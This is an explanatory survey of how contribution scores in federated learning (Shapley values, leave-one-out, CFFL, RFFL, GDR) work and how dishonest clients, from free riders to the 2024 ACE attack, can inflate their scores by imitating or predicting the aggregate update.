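# Model Poisoning Attacks on Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning

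## How federated learning works and how clients' contributions are scored

In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one machine learning model together without sharing their data. A server sends the shared model, called the global model, to the clients, collects the changes they make to it, and combines those changes into a new version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for phones, whose typed text and photos are often too private or too large to collect in one place. Hospitals, insurers, drug companies and banks have since taken an interest. Such organisations usually want to know how much each of them contributed and what each should get for it. Contribution evaluation addresses this by assigning every client a number, its contribution score.

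Several banks may want to train a shared model that predicts the creditworthiness of small firms. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) points out that the larger banks may be reluctant to take part. Ordinary federated learning gives every client the same model, so a small bank with few records would benefit as much as they do. If the model earns money, the banks can instead divide the profit in proportion to their contribution scores. This gives the large banks a reason to join, but it also gives a dishonest bank a reason to manipulate the scores. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to motivate its attack. A bank with poor data that raises its own score takes a larger share of the profit and leaves less for the rest. Lowering a competitor's score would have a similar effect. The dishonest bank does not want to damage the model, because it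 intends to use it too.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, usually dozens of them. At the start of round $t$ the server broadcasts the current global model, a long list of parameters $w^t$, to all clients or to a random selection. Client $k$ starts from $w^t$ and makes a few passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error. It arrives at a local model $w_k^{t+1}$ and sends the server the difference, its update:

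$$\Delta_k^t = w_k^{t+1} - w^t$$

The server then combines the updates by its aggregation rule. The standard rule is FedAvg, from the paper by McMahan and colleagues, an average weighted by data size:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k^t$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. Three banks with 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 loan records would have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The server then sends the new global model to the clients, and the next round begins.

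The averaging works because the models share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average had a lower loss (a measure of error) on the full training set than either original model when both had started from the same random parameters, but it was a bad model when they had started from different ones.

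*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) divides a server that pays its clients into four components, which aggregate the updates, evaluate contributions, convert the evaluations into rewards and distribute the rewards. Aggregation and evaluation run in parallel on the same updates, so a client that sends a crafted update affects both the model and the scores.

Much of the difficulty in scoring comes from differences between the clients' data. If all clients' examples were drawn at random from the same pool, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and a model's error on one client's data would on average equal its error on all the clients' data. Real clients hold non-IID data, which differ in amount, classes or quality, so one client's data can be arbitrarily unrepresentative of the whole. Experimenters imitate this by dividing a standard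 image collection unevenly. Xu, Jia and colleagues gave ten clients between 110 and 1,086 handwritten digits each in one experiment, and in another gave some clients digits from only six of the ten classes and others digits from all ten. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) divided images among five clients at random, and in their most uneven split one client held 51.1% of the data and another 6.1%.

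### Two scores for three clients

The easiest way to score clients is to rely on what they report about themselves. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists several payment schemes that used clients' reports of their data size, data quality or bandwidth, and notes that these schemes need the reports to be true. Other methods derive the score from something the server can measure.

Many of these start from coalitions. A coalition $S$ is any subset of the clients, and $v(S)$ is the quality of the model that this subset would have trained without the others. The server measures quality on a validation set, held-out data that played no part in the training. The leave-one-out score of client $k$, where $N$ is the set of all clients, is the loss in quality when $k$ alone drops out:

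$$\mathrm{LOO}(k) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\})$$

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages over more situations. Imagine that the clients join one at a time, and credit each with the improvement it brings to those already there. The Shapley value is a client's average credit over all possible orders of joining. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, give it in an equivalent form that runs over coalitions:

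$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

Suppose clients A and B hold the same data and C holds different data. Let the qualities be $v(A)=60$, $v(B)=60$, $v(C)=40$, $v(AB)=60$, $v(AC)=90$, $v(BC)=90$ and $v(ABC)=90$, with 0 for the empty coalition. Adding B to A doesn't change the quality, while adding C to either A or B raises it by 30 points.

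| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28.3 | 28.3 | 33.3 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 30 for C. A and B score 0 because they are duplicates, so removing only one of them doesn't lower quality. But removing both would lower it from 90 to 40. The Shapley value avoids this problem by also counting the orders in which A joins before B.

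Under both definitions, a client's score depends on which other clients take part. Without B, A's Shapley value would be 55 (the average of 60 and 50) and its leave-one-out score would be 50. When B joins, these fall to 28.3 and 0, although A's data and work have not changed. A competitor might deliberately cause the same drop that an honest duplicate causes by accident.

The Shapley value owes its standing to a theorem that it is the only rule with four properties: the scores add up to the quality of the full model (90 in the example), interchangeable clients get equal scores, a client that never adds anything gets zero, and a client's scores for two quality measures add up to its score for their sum. In November 2026, *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) still described it as the canonical solution. The theorem guarantees a fair division of the qualities $v(S)$ that the server has measured, but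 it doesn't protect against a client that influences those measurements.

### From coalitions to updates

Computing an exact Shapley value requires a model for every non-empty coalition of clients, and by the original definition each model needs its own complete federated training run. Three clients form seven such coalitions, ten form 1,023 and twenty form 1,048,575. *Rewarding the Heroes* puts the practical limit at around twenty clients. Sampling only some of the orders in which clients can join helps, but it still leaves thousands of models to train or test.

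Wang and colleagues describe a second obstacle. The Shapley value assumes that the server can evaluate every coalition of clients and that the order in which data enter training does not matter. In federated learning, the server may select different clients in each round, and most combinations never train together. The server also often shrinks the training steps over time, so early data may count for more than late data.

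Their answer is to score each round separately, from the updates that the clients have already sent. For any coalition $S$ the server can put together an approximate model, without asking anyone to train again:

$$w_S^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k^t$$

where $n_S$ is the number of examples the coalition holds. The server tests these rebuilt models on the validation set, computes a Shapley value for the round, and adds up the rounds. Clients that it did not select get zero for that round. The scores in a round sum to that round's improvement in the global model, so the totals sum to the final quality, much as in the original definition. Order now counts: two clients with the same data can end up with different totals if the server happened to pick one of them earlier.

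The shortcut also changes what the server measures. Liu and colleagues describe the updates as surrogates for the datasets, which is fair if clients train honestly. But the server cannot see how a client got its update, so a client that obtains a good one another way is scored as if it had good data.

### The scoring methods

Seven methods recur in the work on attacks. Three of them compare rebuilt models on a validation set. FedSV is the per-round Shapley value of Wang and colleagues. In the version that Xu, Jia and colleagues attacked, a coalition's quality is the reduction in validation loss that its updates achieve,

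$$U^t(S) = L(w^t) - L(w_S^{t+1}),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the server's validation set and the coalition's models count equally, whatever their data size. The server enters $U^t$ in the Shapley formula in place of $v$. The per-round leave-one-out score needs far fewer models. It is $L(w_{-k}^{t+1}) - L(w^{t+1})$, the rise in validation loss when the server leaves client $k$'s update out of the average.

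GTG-Shapley (guided truncation gradient Shapley) approximates the per-round Shapley value. Liu and colleagues found that testing rebuilt models took about 98.5% of the computing time with ten clients, so they looked for tests to skip. If a round barely improves the global model, the server skips it and gives every client a score of zero. Otherwise, it samples orders in which clients could join and tests the model as each client is added. Once the model built from the clients added so far is nearly as good as the model built from all of them, the server stops testing and gives the remaining clients in that order zero credit. Because clients in the first places get most of the credit, the server rotates clients through those places instead of assigning them at random. On handwritten digits with evenly divided data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the best earlier method. Its scores stayed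 within 0.01 of the true Shapley values in four of the five data splits; the exception was the split in which clients held different mixes of digits. Some clients in these tests had noisy images or wrong labels, but none was trying to deceive the server.

CFFL (collaborative fair federated learning), by Lyu, Xu and Wang, also uses a validation set but ignores coalitions. The server adds a client's update to its copy of that client's own model, measures the accuracy $a_k$ of the result, and takes the client's share of the total, $x_k = a_k / \sum_j a_j$. It converts this into a reputation,

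$$c_k = \sinh(\alpha x_k),$$

and averages the result equally with the client's reputation from the round before. The hyperbolic sine stretches differences: at the published setting $\alpha = 5$, a client with a share of 0.30 gets about 2.6 times the reputation of one with 0.15. Reputation then determines how much of the combined update the client may download, so the reward is a better model instead of money. The server expels clients whose reputation falls below a threshold. Lyu and colleagues kept reputation out of the aggregation weights, which follow data size or, where the clients differ in that respect, the number of classes each one holds.

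The remaining methods do without a validation set, which the clients would have to agree on and which the server may not have. They measure direction. The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposed, whatever their lengths. RFFL (robust and fair federated learning), from Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, scores a client by the cosine similarity between its update and the aggregate:

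$$r_k^{t} = \alpha\, r_k^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\cos(\Delta_k^t, \Delta^t)$$

where $\Delta^t$ is the aggregate update and $\alpha$, 0.95 in their experiments, keeps the score from jumping about. The score from one round becomes the client's aggregation weight in the next. It also determines how much the client may download, and the server permanently removes clients that fall below a threshold.

GDR (gradient-driven rewards) is a similar method with a game-theoretic justification. *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines the quality of a coalition as the cosine similarity between its combined update and that of all clients, and uses this measure to calculate each client's Shapley value. Computing exact Shapley values again takes time exponential in the number of clients, so GDR approximates them with the cosine similarity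 between each client's update and the aggregate, with a bound on the error under certain conditions. In a test with five clients, three had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images. Their average scores were 0.194, 0.088 and 0.043, respectively, while the two clients with clean data scored 0.331 and 0.342. The server withheld 83% of the combined update from the lowest-scoring client and about 1% from the highest-scoring one.

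ADP (adaptive weighting) comes from FedAdp, an aggregation rule that, as *FedImp* (2026) describes it, turns the angle between a client's gradient and the global one into that client's weight. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues use it as a score. They keep a running average $\theta_k$ of one minus the cosine similarity over the rounds so far, and compute

$$\mathrm{ADP}(k) = \frac{1 - e^{-1/\theta_k}}{1 + e^{-1/\theta_k}}$$

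A client whose updates always point in the same direction as the aggregate has $\theta_k$ near 0 and a score near 1. If its updates stay at right angles to the aggregate, $\theta_k = 1$ and the score is 0.46.

| Method | Basis of the score | Validation set | Effect of the score on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | Shapley value over rebuilt models | Yes | None |
| Leave-one-out | Loss with and without the client | Yes | None |
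| GTG-Shapley | Sampled, truncated Shapley value | Yes | None |
| CFFL | Accuracy of the client's own model | Yes | Size of download, expulsion |
| GDR | Cosine similarity to the aggregate | No | Aggregation weight, size of download |
| RFFL | Cosine similarity to the aggregate | No | Aggregation weight, size of download, expulsion |
| ADP | Cosine similarity, averaged over rounds | No | Aggregation weight in FedAdp, none where it serves only as a score |

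Similarity to the aggregate is a questionable measure of contribution when data are non-IID. Liu and colleagues object that a client with complementary knowledge may be worth more to the others than one whose knowledge duplicates theirs. Suppose that, of the three clients from before, A and B, which have the same data, both send the update (1, 0), and C sends (0, 1). The equal-weight average is (2/3, 1/3). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with A and B but only 0.45 with C, so the client with the highest Shapley value ranks last. Full Shapley values over cosine similarities, which GDR approximates, also rank C last, with 0.40 each for A and B and 0.20 for C.

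Feeding the score back into the weights makes the problem worse. If each new weight depended only on the latest similarity and the updates kept their directions, C's weight would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth, as the aggregate turned further towards A and B. RFFL's long memory slows this decline but does not reverse it. The GDR experiment with wrong labels does not contradict the example, because its clients differed in data quality, not in subject matter. Under these rules, a dishonest client can raise its score by sending an update that points where the average is going to point. The attack in *ACE*, by Xu and colleagues, is built on predicting that direction.

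### Three aims of a poisoner

In model poisoning, a client sends a deliberately crafted update instead of the one honest training would produce. Most research on it concerns attackers who want to ruin the global model's accuracy. Xu and Lyu, for instance, tested RFFL against clients that multiplied their updates by -100 or randomised the signs of the entries. Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, so that the model gives the answer they want when an input contains a trigger they have chosen, such as a small mark in an image, and behaves normally otherwise.

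In score manipulation, the attacker instead wants the server to assign the wrong contribution scores, and has several reasons not to damage the model. The attacker receives the model, which is often better than one it could train on its own data. If the reward is a share of the profit, a bad model reduces that reward. A drop in accuracy might also prompt an investigation. If the server scores updates on a validation set, the most direct way to get a high score is to submit an update that performs well on that set, which also tends to improve the global model. Pejo and colleagues therefore call this an attack on the fairness of the reward system, not on the model's performance.

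Manipulating scores conflicts with improving the model when the target is a rival. An honest client's score reflects how much it helps the model, so lowering that score tends to mean undoing some of the help. Pejo and colleagues treat the attacker as a rational party that weighs the quality of the model, its own score and the scores of others. An attacker who cares about the model's quality has to limit the damage deliberately.

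Because the aims differ, defences against sabotage may not catch attempts to inflate a contribution score. Many existing defences look for updates that differ sharply from the rest, on the assumption that a saboteur's update will, but an update crafted to earn a high similarity score need not differ in this way.

### What the attacker may know

Every attacker has its own data and full control over what it sends. In standard federated learning, it also receives the global model each round. If it stores a few past versions, it can subtract one from the next to calculate exactly how the server changed the model. Xu, Jia and colleagues assume no more than this about the training itself, with about three stored models. CFFL, GDR and RFFL as first designed would make this calculation harder, because they send low-scoring clients only part of the combined update.

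Assuming that the attacker also knows the scoring rule is a modest addition. Servers have reason to publish the rule, since clients are unlikely to accept payment by a formula they cannot inspect. A server can publish the rule without revealing its settings or the scores in each round, and RFFL hides the reputations from the clients. An attacker who knows only the rule knows what kind of update earns credit but cannot check how much credit it received.

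An attacker with access to the validation set is much stronger, because it can compute the quality of a candidate model itself and adjust its update before sending it. The attacker in *ACE* does not have this access. Pejo and colleagues assume that theirs does, arguing that clients usually know which benchmark their scores depend on. This is plausible for a group of companies that had to agree on the test data beforehand, but less so if the server collected the data privately.

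The strongest attacker also sees the other clients' updates before it sends its own. It can then rebuild the same coalitions as the server and compute every score in advance. Pejo and colleagues also assume this, calling it a hypothetical worst case, so their results are best read as a measure of how far scores can be manipulated. They suggest the dishonest client could see the updates by hosting the server itself, in a system where the other clients can verify the scoring but not the rest of the training, or by colluding with the network provider to eavesdrop on updates in transit.

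## Free riders and the hope placed in scoring, 2019 to 2023

The first dishonest clients studied in connection with rewards were much weaker than this, because they saw neither the validation set nor the other clients' updates and usually had no data. A free rider is a client that takes the global model, or a payment, without doing the training it claims to do. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first paper to examine them in this setting. A client might free ride because it lacks suitable data, is unwilling to expose its data, or wants to save computing time. It still has to send an update every round, and it has little besides the models it has received from which to make one. Over the next few years, several groups proposed contribution scores as the solution to free riding.

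### Faking an update

The simplest free rider returns the global model unchanged, so its update is zero. The server can spot this immediately because honest training always changes the model.

A free rider can also submit random numbers, which are less obviously fake. Lin and colleagues tested this with one free rider among 100 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits, drawing every entry of its update uniformly from a range $[-R, R]$. With $R = 0.0001$, the entries varied far less than those of honest updates, but with $R = 0.001$, their spread was indistinguishable after about ten rounds. An attacker with some experience of training could guess a suitable range. However, random updates with a realistic spread still point in an arbitrary direction. An anomaly detector that examined whole updates identified the free rider both early and late in training, even when most honest clients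 held images of only one digit.

Their next attack, delta weights, gets the direction roughly right. The free rider subtracts the previous global model from the current one and sends the difference:

$$\Delta_f^t = w^t - w^{t-1}$$

This is the previous round's combined update, so the free rider submits everyone's work one round late. After the first few rounds the model changes only slightly each time, so Lin and colleagues reasoned that last round's average would look much like this round's honest updates. They expected it to pass any check that only looks for a drop in accuracy on a validation set.

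Delta weights have two weaknesses. First, if several free riders use them, they all send exactly the same update. Lin and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise in an "advanced" version. The noise also brings the spread of the entries closer to that of honest updates. Second, when clients take part only in some rounds, the free rider's two stored models may be many rounds apart, and their difference is then too large to pass for one round's work. In a test that combined random participation with privacy noise, the detector caught all 20 free riders among the 100 clients.

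These fakes became standard test cases. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) includes random values and delta weights among its comparison attacks, and *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) still includes delta weights with and without noise.

### Why the global model survives

A free rider wants a good model, so its fake updates must not spoil the training. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, worked out when such updates leave the training unharmed. They had in mind medical collaborations, such as those on breast cancer and drug discovery, where data are scarce and the trained model may be worth a lot of money. Their plain free rider returns the model it received, while their disguised one adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to imitate the randomness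 of real training.

The plain case needs only a little algebra. Suppose the honest clients hold $n_H$ examples and the free riders claim to hold $n_F$, so that $n = n_H + n_F$. The free riders' updates are zero, and FedAvg becomes

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{n_H}{n} \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} \frac{n_k}{n_H}\,\Delta_k^t$$

Free riders shorten the step that the honest clients would have taken alone from the same model, but they don't change its direction. Training settles at the point where the honest updates cancel out, which is the same with or without free riders.

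Fraboni and colleagues proved a version of this that allows for randomness and disguise. Let $\tilde w^t$ be the value of one model parameter after $t$ rounds with free riders, and $w^t$ its value in a separate training run without them. As $t$ grows, the expected difference goes to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde w^t - w^t] \to 0$$

With one disguised free rider, the variance of the difference approaches

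$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{n^2} + \frac{1}{n_H^2}\right)\sum_k (n_k \rho_k)^2 + \frac{n_F^2}{n^2}\varphi^2}{1 - \left(\varepsilon + \frac{n_F}{n}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over the honest clients. $\rho_k$ is the standard deviation of the noise in client $k$'s training, and $\varphi$ is the standard deviation of the noise the free rider adds, which is zero for a plain free rider. $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the starting model remains after local training. Each honest client ends a round with some fraction of the distance to its own optimum still to cover, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of these fractions, weighted by $n_k/n$.

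The two models agree on average over many possible runs, but they can differ in any single pair of runs. That is also true without free riders, since two honest runs with different random choices produce slightly different models. The variance of the difference goes to zero if both kinds of noise die out during training, and it grows without limit if the free riders claim so much data that the honest clients' share becomes negligible.

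The proof assumes that federated averaging would converge in expectation if all clients were honest, that each client's loss is quadratic near its minimum, and that the training noise is Gaussian. Neural networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the experiments are needed to test whether the result holds for them.

In the main experiment by Fraboni and colleagues, five honest clients, with an average of about 6,400 text samples each, trained a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One, five or 45 free riders joined them, each claiming as much data as the average honest client. The disguised free riders measured the spread of the first change in the global model and added noise of that size, or three times that size, shrinking it in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the training round. For comparison, the researchers repeated the honest training 30 times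 from different starting points.

With one free rider, accuracy was comparable to that of honest training. With five, the loss fell slightly more slowly. With 45, it fell so slowly that training did not reach the optimum in a reasonable number of rounds. This fits the algebra, since each step is a tenth as long when honest clients hold a tenth of the claimed data. The final accuracy was still within the range of the 30 honest runs, because accuracy on this task levels off early. Results on handwritten digits and small photographs were similar.

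A server that monitors only the global model's accuracy may not detect that most of its clients are doing nothing. Fraboni and colleagues also expected defences designed to catch abnormal updates to fail, because a free rider's update barely changes the model.

### Scores as the remedy

If free riders do little harm to the model, the main problem is that they still receive it, or a share of what it earns. Contribution scores seemed well suited to preventing this. A client that never adds anything has a Shapley value of zero, and a server that ties rewards to scores wouldn't need to know how a client produced its update. Lyu and colleagues argued that under CFFL, random updates would do badly on the validation set, so the free rider's reputation would fall and the server would eventually expel it. RFFL was meant to do the same using the direction of the updates, and GDR was meant at least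 to send a free rider less of the combined update.

The argument from direction holds for random noise, because a random vector in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed one. The digit network used by Lin and colleagues had close to 200,000 parameters, and at that size the cosine similarity between noise and an honest update is typically around 0.002. The disguised free riders described by Fraboni and colleagues send only noise, so they should also score close to zero.

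Validation accuracy is less reliable here. In one version of CFFL, clients upload only the largest tenth of their changes, and the server adds these to its own copy of the global model before measuring accuracy. A free rider that uploaded very faint noise would leave that accuracy unchanged. Suppose that late in training four honest clients reach 92% and the free rider 90%. CFFL's formula would give the free rider a normalised reputation of 19.5% for the round, close to the average of 20%. The threshold for expulsion among five clients is far lower, at 6.7% when they differ in data size and 3.3% when they differ in number of classes. However, the free rider would first have to survive the early rounds, when an honest update improves the model much more.

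### What the scores were tested against

Lyu and colleagues tested CFFL with one free rider that always uploaded random values. The server expelled it early every time, with no effect on accuracy or convergence.

Xu and Lyu tested RFFL more widely, adding either two or eleven dishonest clients to ten honest ones on the digit task. The free riders drew every entry of their updates at random between -1 and 1. In the test with two free riders, the server removed both within five rounds. Plain FedAvg also gave the honest clients 97% accuracy in that test, since the random entries averaged out, so RFFL's advantage here was that it denied the free riders the model. RFFL also protected accuracy against saboteurs. When two clients multiplied their updates by -100, honest clients reached 92 to 94% accuracy under RFFL and 10% under FedAvg.

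RFFL did worse against clients that trained normally on partly false labels. These attackers labelled every 1 as a 7 but left the other digits alone, so most of what they learned was right, and the server did not reliably identify them. When eleven of them faced ten honest clients, the honest clients lost reputation until the server removed them. They then trained alone, where the attackers could not affect them, and the best honest model still reached 93.5%. Xu and Lyu also tested five honest clients against two, five or ten attackers, and in almost all of these runs only attackers were left at the end. They acknowledged that the method might not stop more sophisticated adversaries whose updates resemble those of honest clients with poor data.

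The GDR experiments included no attackers, only honest clients whose data differed, and Xu and colleagues left adversaries to future work.

An early study from Delft University of Technology set out to test existing scores on malicious clients. Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with four clients, each holding 6,000 photographs. Up to three of them replaced labels with random wrong ones, at rates from 10% to 100%. The researchers compared three scores:

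- **Influence**, a leave-one-out score based on accuracy.
- **Reputation**, the fraction of five periods in which including the client improved accuracy.
- **The Shapley value.**

On average, all three measures ranked honest clients above attackers. The Shapley value separated them most clearly, while Influence was less reliable at identifying attackers and fluctuated as the rate of wrong labels changed. The evidence is modest, since it comes from only four clients and one kind of attack, but it supported the hope that a good score would expose bad data.

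The attackers in these experiments sent noise, damaged the model or trained on bad labels, but they did not try to improve their scores. Huang and colleagues noticed this gap. Their suggestions for future research included studying a selfish client that crafts updates which "seemingly have high quality without doing actual local training", to profit from the incentive scheme with as little computing as possible.

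Delta weights already came close to this. In the earlier example of clients A, B and C, a fourth client, D, could have no data and send last round's average, (2/3, 1/3). If the others' updates keep their directions, the new average points the same way, so D's cosine similarity to it is 1, compared with 0.89 for A and B and 0.45 for C. A server that scored by similarity would rank the free rider first, and under RFFL or GDR would eventually send it the largest part of the combined update. In real training the average changes direction from round to round, which would lower D's score, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

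Lin and colleagues argued in 2019 that a defence based on cosine similarity would miss delta weights, because the angle of such an update is not unusual. Lyu and colleagues introduced CFFL nine months later, and Xu and Lyu introduced RFFL a year later, but neither group tested its scores against delta weights. They tested clients that added nothing or did damage, and an update that imitates the aggregate does not resemble the updates from either kind of client. In *ACE*, Xu and colleagues extended the imitation by predicting the next global update instead of repeating the last one.

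## The 2024 ACE attack and how it works

A client that could compute contribution scores could try out many updates in private and send the one with the highest score. Most clients can't compute these scores, and if the server doesn't report them afterwards, clients can't learn by trial and error either.

In ACE, which Xu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024, the attacker uses the global models it has already received to predict the aggregate for the coming round, and sends this prediction as its own update. The aggregate draws on every client's data, including the data the server values most, so a client whose update resembles it is likely to score well. In the slides for their talk, Xu and colleagues describe the weakness as a leak in which the global models reveal information about the other clients because training is repeated over many rounds.

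### Why a copy of the aggregate scores well

RFFL and GDR directly reward resemblance to the aggregate, while CFFL rewards the accuracy of the client's own model. If the attacker's update equals the aggregate, the attacker's model is the same as the next global model, which is usually more accurate than a model a client has just trained on its own data.

The effect on scores that compare coalitions is less obvious. Suppose honest clients A and B send the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1). The global model starts at (0, 0), and its loss is its squared distance from the best model, (0.5, 0.5). A free rider, D, has no data but has exactly predicted the average of the honest updates.

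| Coalition | Average update | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| A, B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| A, D | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.375 |
| B, D | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.375 |
| A, B, D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The per-round Shapley values are 0.292 for D and 0.104 each for A and B. D gets 58% of the credit, although A and B would have reached the best model without D. D earns this credit in the small coalitions, where its update supplies what the missing client would have contributed.

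The leave-one-out scores are 0.125 each for A and B and zero for D. An exact copy of the aggregate always scores zero under this rule, because removing it leaves the average unchanged. A score of zero is still better for a client whose poor data would have earned it a negative one. To score above zero, the attacker has to send something else.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one or more clients. The attacker has only those clients' data and the recent global models, and knows the scoring rule but not its settings or the scores in any round. The prediction is the same under every rule. Knowing the rule only helps the attacker choose between two refinements, repeated prediction and amplification.

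If $M$ is the set of clients the attacker controls and $E$ is the server's scoring rule, the attacker would ideally choose its updates $\hat g_i$ in each round to maximise

$$\sum_{i \in M} E(\hat g_i)$$

Xu and colleagues set four goals for a practical substitute:

- **Effective:** the attacker should score much higher than it would by training honestly.
- **Efficient:** the attack should need little computing and communication, since clients may be phones or other small devices.
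- **Performance preserving:** the final global model should be about as accurate as without the attack.
- **Independent of the aggregation rule:** the attack should work however the server combines the updates.

A good prediction largely achieves the third goal. If the attacker sends exactly the average of the honest updates, including its update leaves the weighted average unchanged, so it does not slow training as the zero updates studied by Fraboni and colleagues do. The resemblance to honest updates also makes the attacker harder to catch. *FRIDA* (2024), a paper on detecting free riders, notes that many detection methods miss ACE for this reason.

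For the fourth goal, the attacker predicts from the sequence of global models, regardless of the formula that produced them. But it needs the full models, so the partial downloads in the original RFFL would hamper an attacker that started with a low reputation.

### Predicting the next aggregate

Xu and colleagues write updates with the opposite sign from the one used so far, so their aggregate, $g^t = w^t - w^{t+1}$, is the amount the server subtracts from the model. The cosine similarities stay the same because every update changes sign.

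A free rider using delta weights sends the previous aggregate, $g^{t-1}$, unchanged. ACE adds a correction for how far the model has moved since:

$$\hat g^t = g^{t-1} + H^t\,(w^t - w^{t-1})$$

$H^t$ comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian can vary from one point to another, so the formula uses its average along the straight line between the last two models:

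$$H^t = \int_0^1 H\big(w^{t-1} + z\,(w^t - w^{t-1})\big)\,dz$$

This is a version of the mean value theorem from calculus. The prediction with the true $H^t$ is exact if the aggregate is a smooth function of the current model alone.

The attacker does not have the true $H^t$ and has to estimate it from earlier rounds. With a single parameter, this means finding a slope. Suppose the aggregate is always $g = 0.2w$ and the attacker has received the models 10, 8 and 6.4. Subtracting each from the one before gives aggregates of 2 and 1.6. While the model fell by 2, the aggregate fell by 0.4, so the slope is 0.2. The model has since fallen by another 1.6, so the attacker predicts

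$$\hat g = 1.6 + 0.2 \times (6.4 - 8) = 1.28$$

The true value is $0.2 \times 6.4 = 1.28$, so the prediction is exact. Delta weights would have given 1.6, which is 25% too high.

The prediction is exact because the slope is the same everywhere. If the aggregate were $0.02w^2$ instead, the attacker would receive the models 10, 8 and 6.72 and calculate a slope of 0.36. It would predict 0.82, while the true value is 0.90. The prediction is too low because the slope was estimated between 10 and 8, and the curve is flatter between 8 and 6.72.

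### Replacing the Hessian with L-BFGS

A real network has too many slopes to estimate separately. With 200,000 parameters, about the size of the digit network that Lin and colleagues used, the Hessian has 40 billion entries. But the attacker needs only the Hessian's product with one vector, $v = w^t - w^{t-1}$. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, can approximate this product from a short history of past rounds.

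The history consists of pairs. Each pair records a change in the model, $s$, and the change in the aggregate that went with it, $y$. With one stored pair, the approximation is

$$H^t v \approx \sigma v - \sigma\,\frac{s \cdot v}{s \cdot s}\,s + \frac{y \cdot v}{y \cdot s}\,y, \qquad \sigma = \frac{y \cdot s}{s \cdot s}$$

The first term assumes the same slope, $\sigma$, in every direction. The other two adjust this so that, if the model moves by $s$ again, the formula predicts the recorded change in the aggregate, $y$. In the example with one parameter, the first two terms cancel and the third gives the slope of 0.2.

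With more than one parameter, a single pair is no longer enough to predict the next aggregate exactly. Suppose the aggregate is $(0.5w_1, 0.1w_2)$ and the model starts at (10, 10). The first two aggregates are (5, 1) and (2.5, 0.9), and the next will be (1.25, 0.81). From one pair, L-BFGS predicts (1.28, 0.66). The first entry is nearly right because the model has mostly moved in that direction, but the second is too low. The cosine similarity between the prediction and the true aggregate is still 0.995, compared with 0.974 for delta weights.

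Xu and colleagues store three pairs by default and say that two or three are enough in practice. Three pairs cover the current model and the four before it, but the attacker can store the differences instead of the models. The formula is longer with several pairs, but the only matrix to invert is six by six, however large the network is.

For a neural network, the prediction is only approximate for several reasons. Three pairs cannot describe the slopes in hundreds of thousands of directions, and the slopes change as training proceeds. The aggregate also depends on more than the current model, because clients train on random batches of their data, make several passes over it and, in the ACE experiments, took slightly smaller steps each round. *FedRecover* (2022), which uses the same kind of prediction for another purpose, notes that the theorem requires continuously differentiable gradients.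 The digit and small-photo networks that Xu and colleagues attacked do not strictly meet this condition because they use the ReLU, a common building block whose slope jumps at zero.

### A technique borrowed from defenders

Servers used this prediction method before attackers did. In FLDetector, a defence from 2022, the server predicts each client's next update from the client's previous update and an L-BFGS correction. The server then measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates and removes clients whose updates deviate too much, as *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) explains. Jinyuan Jia, who co-wrote ACE, also worked on FLDetector and FedRecover.

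FedRecover repairs a model after the server has found and removed malicious clients. The server estimates most of the updates the honest clients would have sent, instead of asking them to retrain from the beginning. *FedRecover* reports that using one approximate Hessian for all clients, as FLDetector does, can leave the repaired model close to random guessing, so the method keeps a separate history for each client. An ACE attacker does not have this problem because it predicts only the aggregate.

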